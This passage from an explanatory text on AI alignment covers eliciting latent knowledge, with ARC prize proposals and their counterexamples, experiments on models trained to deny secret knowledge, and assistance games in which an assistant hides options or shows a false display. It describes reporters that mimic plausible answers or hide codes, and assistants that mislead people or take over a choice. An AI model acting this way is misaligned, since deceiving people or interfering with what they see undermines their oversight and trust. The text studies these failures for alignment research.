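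The theorem shows that a risk exists but not how likely it is. It also does not rule out methods that favour honest agents on grounds other than their behaviour in training, such as by examining their internal computations. But it assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which removes the difficulty in the last of Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples.

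Many of the replies to the original problem try to find a difference between the two reporters that doesn't depend on the labels. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for such ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, and it also described a counterexample for each main family of proposals:

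| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the system's internal state | A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | The reporter varies its answers at random among those a person would find plausible |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | The truth is useful | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
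| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering becomes invisible | The system's internal description of the world may itself change abruptly |
| Limit how much of the internal state the reporter may use | An honest answer might need less of it | Predicting what a person will believe sometimes needs even less |

The Center rejects a method if it can describe one plausible situation in which the method would fail. The counterexamples therefore show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, not that they would usually fail.

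Experiments have begun to measure which techniques uncover knowledge that existing models withhold. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. Another language model then tried to discover the secret. Many of the techniques improved on simple baselines. Those that read the models' internal states helped consistently, but the most effective ones needed only control over the text the models were completing. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already withhold information. It scores how honest and complete single answers are, and how much an investigator can learn from ten answers to the same question.

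In both experiments the researchers could score the answers because they already knew the facts. A rater who asks about a hidden failure doesn't have those facts to check the answer against. Success on known secrets is encouraging evidence about a technique, but it doesn't give the error rate that a learner would need to use the answers as equations.

### Raters who act on what they see

A rater in RLHF only judges, but Emmons and colleagues study a person who also makes decisions, in a model called a *partially observable assistance game*. The person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows, and each may see things the other doesn't. An *optimal pair* is a strategy for the person and a strategy for the assistant that together achieve the highest expected reward.

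Letting the person act on what they learn can reverse the assistant's incentive to hide errors. In one example, logging is off by default, and the assistant can turn it on before trying to install CUDA. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation, which raises the expected value to 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on and reveals its failures.

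Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, some optimal pair of policies never involves *observation interference*, which means taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects on the world. But they find three reasons why an assistant that shares the person's goals might interfere.

The assistant may interfere with what the person sees because it has something to communicate. Suppose it knows which of ten versions of CUDA are compatible with the person's other software, and it can influence the person's choice only by removing versions from the list of available ones. It should remove the incompatible ones. The shorter list contains less information about what is available, but it leads the person to a version that works. If the assistant can freely tell the person which version to choose, it no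 longer needs to interfere.

The assistant may also want to learn the person's preferences. In another example, a person chooses between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. They have a weak preference between the brands and a strong preference, unknown to the assistant, about whether a computer has a graphics processor. The assistant can make one of the computers appear to have a graphics processor. The person's choice then reveals the strong preference, which the assistant can use when it later chooses a computer for them. The false display produces a comparison that the true one couldn't, which gives the assistant an extra equation. But it misleads the person, and the assistant interprets the choice correctly only if the person believes the display. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason for misleading the person also disappears if both sides can freely send each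 other messages.

The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The person can learn which setting is better from a short summary, or learn both that and the size of the difference from a long manual. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, a reader of the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and gets 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 on average. A reader of the manual errs more often when the gap is only 1, and gets ½ × 0.731 × 1 + ½ × 0.999 × 7 = 3.86. The summary leads to slightly better decisions, but someone trying to infer the values from those decisions would learn only the average of 4, whereas choices based on the manual would reveal the 1 and the 7 separately.

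In a simulation, a person chose among five products. Each had one quality the person could see and another that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide up to four products. When it had no private information, every product it hid made the result worse, and the best number to hide rose with how much it knew. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself.

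Interpreting such an assistant's behaviour accurately requires knowing its policy. A missing version of CUDA is evidence of incompatibility if the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, but not if it removes versions at random. One belief matrix is therefore no longer enough, because the same list justifies different beliefs under different policies.
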